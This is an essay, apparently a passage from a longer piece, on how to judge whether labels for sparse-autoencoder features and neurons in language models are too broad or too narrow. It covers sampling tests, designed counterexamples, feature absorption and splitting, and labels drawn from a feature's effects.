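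The information ratios gave "scarlet" and "red or blue" the same score and gave the backwards claim, "blue or green", a perfect one. Precision and recall separate all three. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, but F1, like the information ratios, doesn't show whether a description is too narrow or too broad. "Scarlet", which is too narrow, has an F1 of 0.67, and "red or blue", which is too broad, has an F1 of 0.8.

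A shorter description doesn't score higher on either quantity. "Scarlet or crimson" does as well as "red", and so would a complete list of the texts on which a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length, although they think shorter labels are generally more useful.

Precision and recall also depend on the mixture of cases. If 45 per cent of Sophie's targets are scarlet and 5 per cent are crimson, the recall of "scarlet" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Tests of feature labels usually have a very different mixture from ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 passages that make the feature fire and 100 that don't, but say that a typical feature fires on less than 0.01 per cent of passages. Suppose a label covers every passage on which the feature fires and 1 per cent of the others. In the test it covers 101 passages, 100 of them correctly,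 so its precision is 0.99. If the feature fires on 100 of a million ordinary passages, the label covers about 10,100 of the million, and its precision is about 0.01.

A balanced test is still useful for comparing two labels for the same feature. But a precision of 0.99 on such a test doesn't mean the feature fires on 99 per cent of the ordinary texts that fit the label.

### What a random sample misses

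Huang and colleagues show how easily a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If both years are equally common, the label has a precision of 0.5. Bills and colleagues' score used ten texts, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. The fault can only show if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

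1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

When p is 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of samples, nothing in the test counts against a label that is twice too broad. Larger samples help slowly:

| Random texts in the test | Chance of at least one telling text, if 0.1% of texts are telling |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 20, as in EleutherAI's detection test | 2% |
| 100, as in Paulo and colleagues' comparisons | 9.5% |
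| 3,000 | 95% |

Even when a telling text does appear among 200 passages, misjudging it lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues solve this problem by taking test cases from the label itself. They have a model list words or phrases that the label covers and put each one into a sentence, so about half the sentences for the label "2000 and 2001" would contain "2001". On this test, GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8 on the older test had an average precision of only 0.64.

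Franklin-Hall's variable, whose only values are scarlet and cyan, hides a fault in a similar way, though Huang and colleagues don't make the comparison. If those are the only colours tested, the descriptions "scarlet" and "red" both have perfect precision and recall. Random sampling would eventually include "2001", however, while Franklin-Hall's variable excludes crimson altogether.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples tend to be narrow. These labels describe those examples well but miss many texts on which the feature fires more weakly. A test that used only the strongest examples would not reveal these misses. Labels based on examples from the whole range of strengths cover more of the weak cases but are sometimes too broad.

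### Counterexamples that resemble the real thing

A randomly chosen text almost never contains the word "stop", so it usually can't distinguish "the word stop" from "stop after don't or won't", whereas a text about a bus stop can. EleutherAI tried to find such distinguishing texts by looking for passages on which another feature fires, one whose decoder weights point in nearly the same direction as those of the feature being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same idea and reports separate scores for random counterexamples and these harder ones.

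Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook that one feature may respond to several things. Their labelling method revises a description repeatedly, exploring alternatives in a tree, and writes it as separate components instead of a single phrase. They report that both changes improve the descriptions. They also select counterexamples by similarity, and report that these closer counterexamples expose biases in existing scoring methods.

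In the case of the "stop" unit, a labeller might start with "the word stop", find that the unit doesn't fire on "bus stop", and narrow the label to "stop after don't". The unit does fire on "won't stop", so the labeller then widens the label. Texts that fit a label but don't make the unit fire are only grounds for narrowing it, so the labeller also needs varied texts on which the unit does fire. Without them, revision could end with a precise label that misses half the cases.

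Even with good counterexamples, these tests can miss that one label may fit many features. McCann (2026) studies this problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, using 722 features that people had labelled by hand in two language models. Of these, 82 per cent shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Knowing a feature's label gave 6.65 of the 9.5 bits needed to identify it. In effect, the relation between labels and features lacks one-to-one specificity, although McCann doesn't use that term.

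Several features can share a label without it being too broad. If features in different layers all fire on plural nouns and nothing else, the label "plural nouns" has perfect precision and recall for each. But the annotators noted that some of the 101 features fire in algebra or scientific contexts, and the label is probably too broad for those. McCann proposes a score that would test this. The scorer gets two texts, one on which only the labelled feature fires and one on which only a similar feature fires, and has to use the label to tell which is which. If the label fits both features equally well, the scorer would do no better than chance. McCann doesn't test the score on a model.

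### Writing new texts

Tests that sample existing text are observational, however carefully the researcher chooses the sample. If "video" mostly appears in passages about recorded evidence, sampling may not reveal whether a feature responds to the word or the topic. A researcher can separate the two by writing a passage about music videos, which is an intervention on the text rather than on the feature.

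Tests of labels use either passive sampling, which takes texts as they occur, or designed contrasts, which are texts written to separate two descriptions. Writing the texts lets a researcher change one part and keep the rest. Few papers describe the tests in these terms, but *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes close when it contrasts passive, single-pass labelling with an active process that tests explanations.

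The "video" example comes from a post by Parkhamchuk and Payne on the forum LessWrong, which describes an automated labeller that can write its own test cases. These can include texts that should make the feature fire, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ only in the suspected trigger, and odd cases meant to break the current description. In the "video" case, texts that shouldn't make the feature fire showed that it responded to recorded evidence and not to videos in general.

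A simpler designed test, generation scoring, has a model write texts that fit a label and counts how many make the feature fire. This estimates precision on the kinds of text the model writes. EleutherAI applied it to 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of them, none of the texts made the feature fire. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a case where the label seems to be at fault. A public database described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that label never made the feature fire. Texts written from a narrower label about the programming language Dart made it fire strongly.

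Generation scoring doesn't measure recall. Every text written to fit the label "stop after don't" should make the unit fire, so the label would get a perfect score even though it misses "won't stop".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used designed texts to test a more ambitious label, "reasoning features". Other researchers had identified these by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text and picking the features whose activity differed most. The two kinds of text also differ in style, for example in how often they contain "wait" or "let". The team selected 100 candidates in the same way for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45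 to 90 per cent of the candidates became significantly more active.

A language model wrote two kinds of counterexample for the remaining candidates analysed. One was text that contained no reasoning but still made the feature fire, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. The other paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature no longer fired. No feature passed all the tests.

For such a feature, the label "reasoning" is both too broad and too narrow, since it covers paraphrases on which the feature doesn't fire and excludes the coffee machine example. Widening or narrowing the label would fix only one of these errors, so it needs to describe something else, perhaps a style of writing. The experiment doesn't establish how common the errors are in ordinary text, because the model was used to search for failures. A feature could fire on nearly all natural reasoning and little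 else and still fail this test. Designed contrasts are good for finding where a label is wrong, but a large enough passive sample is better for estimating how often.

### Do features fire on new texts like their examples?

If a feature doesn't fire on a text written to fit its label, the label may be wrong or the writer may have misread it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by using no label. They show a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and have it write ten similar ones. For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, the model might write about a watermelon-eating competition. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires.

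In their main experiment, they sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the smaller Gemma-2 model. They dropped features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, and features that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. This left 2,061 features, most of which had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

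Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but only 82 of the 1,347 features did, or 6 per cent. The measurement is also coarse, with ten passages per feature. If the passages are independent, a feature that fires on 70 per cent of similar texts has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. A feature that fires on 90 per cent would almost never score so low, so chance is unlikely to explain all 82 cases.

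Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new passages resembled the old ones. Human judges compared each passage with examples that had made the feature fire, without knowing where the passage came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 passages that had failed to make a feature fire as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated.

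"Sensitivity" is another name for recall in statistics, which can cause confusion here. Suppose a feature labeled "watermelon" doesn't fire on a text about watermelons. If we treat the feature as a detector of watermelons, this miss lowers the feature's recall. If we instead use the label to predict when the feature fires, the text is a false positive, which lowers the label's precision. Low sensitivity is therefore evidence that the obvious label is too broad.

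Tian and colleagues regard low sensitivity as a defect of the feature. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specialised feature fires in place of a general one. But the feature may also be responding consistently to something that neither the writer nor the judges noticed. Suppose a feature fires only on "stop" after a contraction ending in "n't". Someone who saw "don't stop" and "won't stop" might write "never stop" as a similar example, and a judge might accept it. The feature would not fire, which would mean that the description "stop after a negative" is too broad, not that the feature is unreliable.

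In this study, average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. At a fixed width, it rose when more features were active at once. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, and measured how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. By contrast, they found that the average among rarer features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of active features rose from 32 to 128, while width made little difference.

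The two results are hard to compare because the SAEs were of different kinds and the "rarer" features in the paraphrase study fired on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, which is frequent by the standards of Tian and colleagues. A paraphrase also changes the wording, so a feature that responds to a particular word should stop firing when that word is replaced. If a feature often fails to fire on paraphrases, that counts against a label about meaning but not one about wording.

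### An audit of 50 labels

Before building their labeller, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that EleutherAI's Delphi software gave to the first 50 features of an SAE on the same small Gemma-2 model. They wrote their own labels for comparison and judged whether each automatic label was accurate, concise and clear about its limits. By their standards, 19 of the 50 automatic labels failed.

Seven of the failed labels, or 14 per cent of the 50 tested, were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the factually wrong labels referred to "short substrings", although the feature fired on tokens ending in "u". Even if the 50 features were a random sample, the overall failure rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 52 per cent.

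The post also compares human-written labels with Delphi's labels for 27 features. The human labelers could test their own prompts and turn features up or down, and they wrote labels to meet the audit's criteria. Their labels averaged 58 per cent on detection, while Delphi's averaged 85 per cent. For one feature, Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5 per cent. The human label added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 per cent.

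If the human label is correct, Delphi's is too narrow. Delphi's label could still score well if nearly all the firing passages in the test contained "so far". But that wouldn't explain the human label's low score, since it also covers "so far". Parkhamchuk and Payne think detailed, qualified labels confuse the scoring model. A detection score measures how well a particular scorer can use a label, so a label of the right breadth can score lower than a cruder one that is easier to apply.

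Scores can also be too generous. In a case study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers examined features from an SAE on a larger Gemma-2 model. One of the paper's authors, with help from a language model, then made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one researcher had classified by hand. Among the features with no coherent pattern in the reference set, a rule based only on automatic measures classified 58 per cent as well explained.

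Kim and colleagues also report that the researchers judged between 45 and 51 per cent of all 16,384 features to be well explained. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each researcher classified only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. On the reference set, the classifier was much less reliable than the manual judgements. Most of the features that were not well explained also had no discernible pattern, so no label, broad or narrow, would have fitted them.

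### What the feature does to the output

Even perfect precision and recall wouldn't show whether the model uses the feature. Tests on designed texts don't show this either, because changing the text, for example from "don't stop" to "bus stop", also changes much of the other activity in the network.

Input tests may even favour the wrong kind of label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description of when it fires. Its label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on the interpretability of their effects. In the forum audit, a human labelled one feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. That label scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5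 per cent.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list ten studies that evaluate labels by simulation and only three that evaluate them by intervening on the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses sentiment to explain why both are needed. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, change the sentiment of the model's output when amplified, or carry the information the model uses to determine sentiment. Input tests check only the first. To check the other two, a researcher has to change the feature while keeping the text the same.

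## When the feature itself is the wrong size

Sometimes a label fits badly because of the feature rather than the label. The "don't stop" neuron has a simple trigger that "the word stop" describes badly, so a better label fixes the problem. But suppose a feature fires on most words that begin with S, except "short" and a few hundred others that have nothing obvious in common. "Starts with S" is too broad for this feature, and narrowing it means listing the exceptions, so no short label will be the right size. It makes more sense to describe a different unit, such as a feature from another SAE, a group of features, or a direction found without an SAE.

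The boundary between the two cases is not sharp. A long enough list will fit any feature, and a feature that seems to have no simple trigger may have one that nobody has thought of.

### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single general feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. It also cites Leask and colleagues' finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

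Even if each narrower feature has a label that fits it exactly, a causal claim about just one of them is too narrow if the model relies on the general category. Suppose a model capitalises the next word after either a full stop or a question mark. The claim "the full-stop feature causes the capital" is then too narrow in the same way as "scarlet". Treating the two features as one unit fixes this.

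Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a split in an SAE for Gemma-2. One feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier for L-words gained about 0.08 in F1 when it used two features instead of one, and hardly improved with more. The researchers don't regard this split as a problem, since both features are easy to identify.

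### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't fire in some cases where a narrower feature fires instead. Bussmann and colleagues saw this in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

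Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reward this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activity x is s for an ordinary S-word and s + h for "short", which also starts with S. The two features fire with strengths

z₁ = ReLU((s − δh)·x) and z₂ = ReLU(h·x),

and they write back s and h + δs. The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For "short", z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, so the SAE rebuilds

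(1 − δ)s + (h + δs) = s + h.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so absorption doesn't reduce accuracy. But it lowers the total activity, which training penalises. If "short" makes up a share p of the inputs and other S-words a share q, the average total is q + (2 − δ)p. In one of their simulations, the general property was present 25 per cent of the time and the narrow one 5 per cent, so p is 0.05 and q is 0.20. Full absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE they trained showed it. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active have no such penalty, but absorption lets them use another feature, and it appeared in simulations of these SAEs too.

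After full absorption, the label "starts with S" is too broad to describe when the first feature fires, but it describes exactly what the feature writes. The label "short" correctly describes when the second feature fires but leaves out part of what it writes.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues chose first letters for their main experiments because a program can check the answers. They gave Gemma-2 a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with its first letter, T, and then a new word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activity as input, on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. They then found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe and measured how well the feature's firing identified words starting with that letter.

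No SAE matched the probes. When few features were active at once, the letter features rarely fired on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did, so a label like "starts with S" was too broad. When many features were active, the letter features fired on most words that started with their letter and on many that didn't, so the same label was too narrow.

One feature in an early layer picked out words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second feature, which fired on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired instead. It pointed in the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as the first feature, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating only the part of it that did not lie along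 the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the "short" feature.

To measure how common this is, they counted a word as absorbed if three things held:

1. The probe identified its letter correctly.
2. All the main features for that letter were silent.
3. Some other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest ablation effect.

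The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. They consider this rate an underestimate because it excludes words that several features absorb together and cases where the main feature still fires weakly.

Later measurements on Gemma-2 give a rough idea of the problem's size. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, and the blogger kubadvorak tested some SAEs released by Google in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*.

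| SAEs | Features active at once | Absorption rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-k, 65,000 features | 20 to 40 | 22–32% | Zhang and colleagues |
| top-k, all widths | 160 or more | at most 2.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ReLU, all widths | 18 to 694 | at most 7.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Google's, 16,000 features | 22 | 12.7% | kubadvorak |
| Google's, 16,000 features | 445 | 1.0% | kubadvorak |

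Absorption rates depend on the measure as well as the SAE. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. When kubadvorak tested both measures on whether a word has a capital letter, the calculation gave an absorption rate of 12 per cent, against 3 per cent for random directions, while ablation showed no absorption in 727 words. A feature may contribute along a direction that the model doesn't use.

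A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee good features. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the letter features fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of the words starting with their letter. Few of the misses counted as absorption, because no other feature represented the letter.

### Why the label looks right

Suppose a feature fires on words that start with L, except for a few that narrower features, such as one for "lion", have absorbed. Every word that activates the feature fits the label "starts with L", so testing the label on those words won't reveal the exceptions. The exceptions are all among the words that don't activate the feature, and a random sample of those will seldom include one.

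The word "lion" is an exception only because this particular SAE has a lion feature, so predicting the exceptions requires knowing the SAE's other features.

A commenter on the forum post announcing *A is for Absorption* asked whether the fault lies in the labelling. It seems to when there is only one exception, since a label can say that a feature fires on words that start with "e" except "elephant". But Zhang and colleagues found that most absorbing features cover a single word or stem, and that each typically accounts for about 1 per cent of the general feature's misses, so a correct label would need dozens of exceptions. Sometimes a short exception would cover many of the misses. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 tokens, and a single feature for "st" fired on 306 of them.

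A feature can also miss words for other reasons. The feature for B missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-", and no other feature took over its role for them. The model seems to encode the first letter of these verbs only weakly, so changing the SAE might not help.

In top-k SAEs, an absorbed general feature seldom ranks just below the cut-off. With 80 or more features active, its typical rank on the affected words was between 500 and 2,900. By contrast, Huang and colleagues, working with paraphrases, could predict which features would drop out by how close they were to the cut-off.

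Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing how SAEs are trained. Their "Matryoshka" SAEs contain smaller SAEs nested inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the model's activity using only its own features. A general feature in the smallest SAE therefore has to cover cases that a narrower feature outside it would otherwise take over. This reduced absorption but also slightly reduced accuracy. However, *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that the inner SAEs are too small for all the concepts in the data, and small SAEs tend to mix correlated concepts in one feature. Giving the inner SAEs more weight in training reduces absorption but increases this mixing. An intermediate weight did better than either extreme on several tests.

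### Labels that list alternatives

A mixed feature needs a label with "or" in it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict its firing perfectly. The label also names a lumped cause, like "red target or food or tickling" in Sophie's case, though Zhang and Wang don't make the comparison.

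Woodward's distinction between a variable and its values can be applied to such labels. "Stop after don't or won't" lists two values of one variable, because only one word can come directly before "stop", so that label is fine. Socrates and Los Angeles are separate variables, because they can appear in a text together, separately or not at all. The label for a feature that fires on either should therefore present them as two causes of firing. Blocking the earlier components that carry information about Socrates would test whether the two causes also act by separate routes.

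Some lists of what a neuron responds to are poor descriptions of a single cause. Zhang and colleagues discuss a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars, and cite an argument by Cammarata that it detects a shape they share. If so, the neuron should fire on other objects with that shape, but not on a cat whose pose hides it. The shape would then be one variable, and the neuron would be a good unit that "cat or car" describes badly.

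Even when a feature has two different triggers, its firing is a single variable, and one description of its effect is enough if the firing changes the output in the same way after either trigger.

Features with several triggers can also be more useful in combination. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features that often fire together, and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both fire. For 31 per cent of the pairs, the description predicted these tokens well. In one pair, one feature fired on forms of "add" and its translations, and the other on verbs of arranging and sorting. They fired together on verbs for adding, inserting, attaching and removing, a group that neither feature picks out alone. But six of the overlaps had no describable pattern, including one from a pair that fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

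### How often features match and nest

Human categories often nest. For example, every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Zhang and colleagues asked whether features nest too. For each letter, they took the features that fire on at least 70 per cent of tokens that start with it and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. They counted this feature as a match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens it fired on started with the letter.

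The feature matched the letter in only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter. In 55 per cent, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but typically fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The feature for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a B near the start. Choosing the feature with the best F1 instead gave the same 5 per cent.

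The researchers tried widening the label to "the letter is among the first two letters", "among the first three", "contains the letter" and rules that a language model wrote, but none reached an F1 above 0.65 over the whole vocabulary. One rule for B scored 0.93 on a smaller sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. These results suggest that the problem is in the units, although a better rule may exist.

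Nesting was even rarer, with only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 prefix pairs such as "wa" and "w" having a feature for the longer prefix inside a different feature for the shorter one. In 39 per cent of pairs, a single feature covered both prefixes, and in 29 per cent neither feature contained the other. The feature for "tw" was nested inside the one for W instead of the one for T.

Starting from the features gave better results. For each feature, the researchers found the smallest other feature that contained it, then tested whether the narrower feature was a kind of the broader one. When the containing feature fired on under 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of pairs passed. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN sat inside one for news media. But 87 per cent of the contained features sat inside one that fired more often than that, and when the containing feature fired on over 10 per cent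 of tokens, only 3 per cent of pairs passed. These results come from one layer of one model, and the matching results concern only spelling, but they suggest that an SAE's own hierarchy is a better guide to its features than a human one.

### Many features with one description

So far, one feature has had too many triggers or too many exceptions. McCann describes the reverse problem, in which many features have the same label. The 722 features in that study had only 235 different labels, so each label covered about three features on average. The features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to more than 722 even without the one reported duplicate.)

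| Label | Features with this label |
|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 |
| plural NPs (noun phrases) | 19 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 |

Each feature has one label, but several features can share a label. Knowing the label therefore still leaves the equivalent of a choice among about seven equally likely features. The relation between feature and label scores 6.65/9.5, or 0.70, on Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality ratio, which also measures one-to-one specificity.

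Sharing a label across layers isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that carries information about plurals from layer to layer would need several features for it. Of the 106 labels annotators used more than once, 60 covered features in at least two layers, and adding the layer to the label would distinguish many of these features. But some labels do leave something out. Annotators added notes to 70 features, and 39 of the notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

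The figure also describes labels rather than causes. One-to-one specificity in the philosophical sense would require that a plural noun activate only one feature and that nothing else activate that feature. If a plural noun activates dozens of features, the claim "the model uses a plural-noun feature to choose the verb" may be true without identifying which feature is the cause.

McCann's simpler correction divides a label's score by the number of features that share it. This would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even for features that the label describes perfectly, and the sharing may be a fact about the model rather than a flaw in the label.

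### Whether there is a right size

Zhang and Wang propose that features should be "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. They list five requirements: no duplicates, no missing concepts, no mixed features, no features that never fire, and few features active at once. An SAE with fewer features than there are concepts will miss some concepts or combine several in one feature, while an SAE with more will have some features that are duplicates or never fire.

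The study covered over 600 SAEs. For each sampled feature, a language model used the feature's label to rank three texts by how strongly the feature fired. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. For the quarter of features that contribute most to an SAE's total activity, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven SAE designs. The most active features also tended to have more near-duplicates (features with nearly the same decoder weights).

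In one SAE, a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" had similar decoder weights. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither was active, the changes in the output were almost identical. They call this combination of different triggers and similar effects "sharding" and don't mention proportionality. But a claim that credits the effect to the first feature alone is too narrow, because the second would have produced it too, just as a pigeon that pecks at anything red would peck at crimson as well as scarlet.

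The proposal assumes that a layer has an ideal number of concepts, although Zhang and Wang accept that this number depends on the chosen level of detail. Others doubt that one level is enough. In the forum discussion of *A is for Absorption*, a commenter suggested using many decompositions and choosing whichever is useful in context. Chanin and colleagues likewise say that a single "starts with L" feature may be more useful in some contexts and a pair for "L" and "l" in others.

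The right size for a feature can depend on the task. In the spelling task, the correct answer is a capital L for both "lion" and "Lion", so the single feature is the right size and the split adds a distinction that doesn't affect the answer. The split would matter if the task were to copy the word. This is Woodward's point that proportionality is relative to an effect, although Chanin and colleagues don't cite him.

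It is harder to defend absorption this way, since few purposes would call for a feature that covers "sand" but not "short". Choosing a different setting doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues compared three top-k SAEs with 65,000 features each:

| Features active at once | How often the letter feature fires when a narrower one does | Share of the letter feature's tokens that start with the letter |
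|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% |
| 160 | 91% | 42% |
| 640 | 99% | 16% |

A researcher would choose the first SAE to keep false alarms low, or the last to keep misses low. At the middle setting, absorption has nearly disappeared, but the letter feature fires mostly on tokens that start with other letters.

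## Descriptions put to both observation and intervention

Researchers can test a label for any unit by both observation and intervention. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested labels for single neurons, and the labels did badly on both kinds of test.

### The neuron labels of 2023

GPT-4 wrote labels for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's simulation test, so their sample came from the top 0.6 per cent. They tested each label on 20 sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit it. To find cases that the label missed, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered that text.

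Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Many labels were therefore too broad and too narrow at once. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels carried some information. Among the 300, OpenAI's score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1), though the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation for a correlation to detect.

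Some labels have no definite scope to test. For example, one GPT-4 label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks are included. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

For the intervention test, they chose four common subjects (numbers, verbs, times and places), which account for 27 per cent of all labels. They then set tasks that depend on each subject, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. As in the "year after" example, they replaced some neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the answer changed to match that input.

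The researchers selected neurons in three ways: at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the subject, or by how well their activity tracked the relevant words in the test inputs. They swapped between 1 and 100 per cent of the neurons. On most tasks, the neurons selected by label did about as well as the random ones. Neurons selected by labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than those selected by activity. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activity best tracked the words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

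Using these labels to decide which neurons to edit would therefore work little better than choosing at random. The labelled neurons may still have an effect. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron whose replacement changed the model's answer in the expected way, and the best selections involved hundreds of neurons. If hundreds carry the same information, replacing one may change nothing, just as the window still breaks without Suzy's throw if Billy throws instead. Neurons with the same label may also do different jobs. One might detect a number and another compare two numbers, so a task that tests comparison would miss the neuron that detects a number.

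Selection by activity is an observational method, and it worked well, although it had the advantage of using the test's own inputs. The result therefore does not show that observation is a poor guide to causes. A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that the labels described firing inaccurately.

Even as a group, neurons with similar labels predicted the labelled concept only slightly better than random neurons did. A classifier that read 16 similarly labelled neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that read 16 random neurons.

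### Labels drawn from a feature's effects

By 2025, many researchers were labelling SAE features instead of neurons, but they still based most labels on the texts that make a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of labelling features by their effects. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activity into a score for each word, which shows the words the feature most promotes and suppresses. The second turns the feature up on 32 random passages and records which words' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then summarises the resulting list of words in a phrase.

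The researchers tested each label against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the feature was more active on average in the first five. For the output test, they turned up the feature and two random features, each separately, while the model continued a few open-ended prompts. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

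Across about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, labels written from inputs did better on the input test, and labels written from effects did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, and in Gemma-2 they improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent. However, an elaborate labeller designed to predict firing did slightly better than the combined labels on the input test.

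A label that passes these tests has roughly the right subject, but passing is little evidence that it has the right breadth. "The word stop" would pass the input test for the "don't stop" neuron if only one of the five sentences contained "don't stop", provided the neuron didn't fire on the other sentences. The output test compares the feature only with two random ones, so a label could be several times too broad and still be the best match.

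Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features whose input and output labels had both passed the tests, and compared the two labels by hand.

| How the two labels compare | Share of features |
|---|---|
| nearly the same | 41% |
| different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| the output label is more general | 23% |
| no clear relation | 13% |

Where the output label is more general, a researcher who used the input label to describe the feature's effects would describe them too narrowly.

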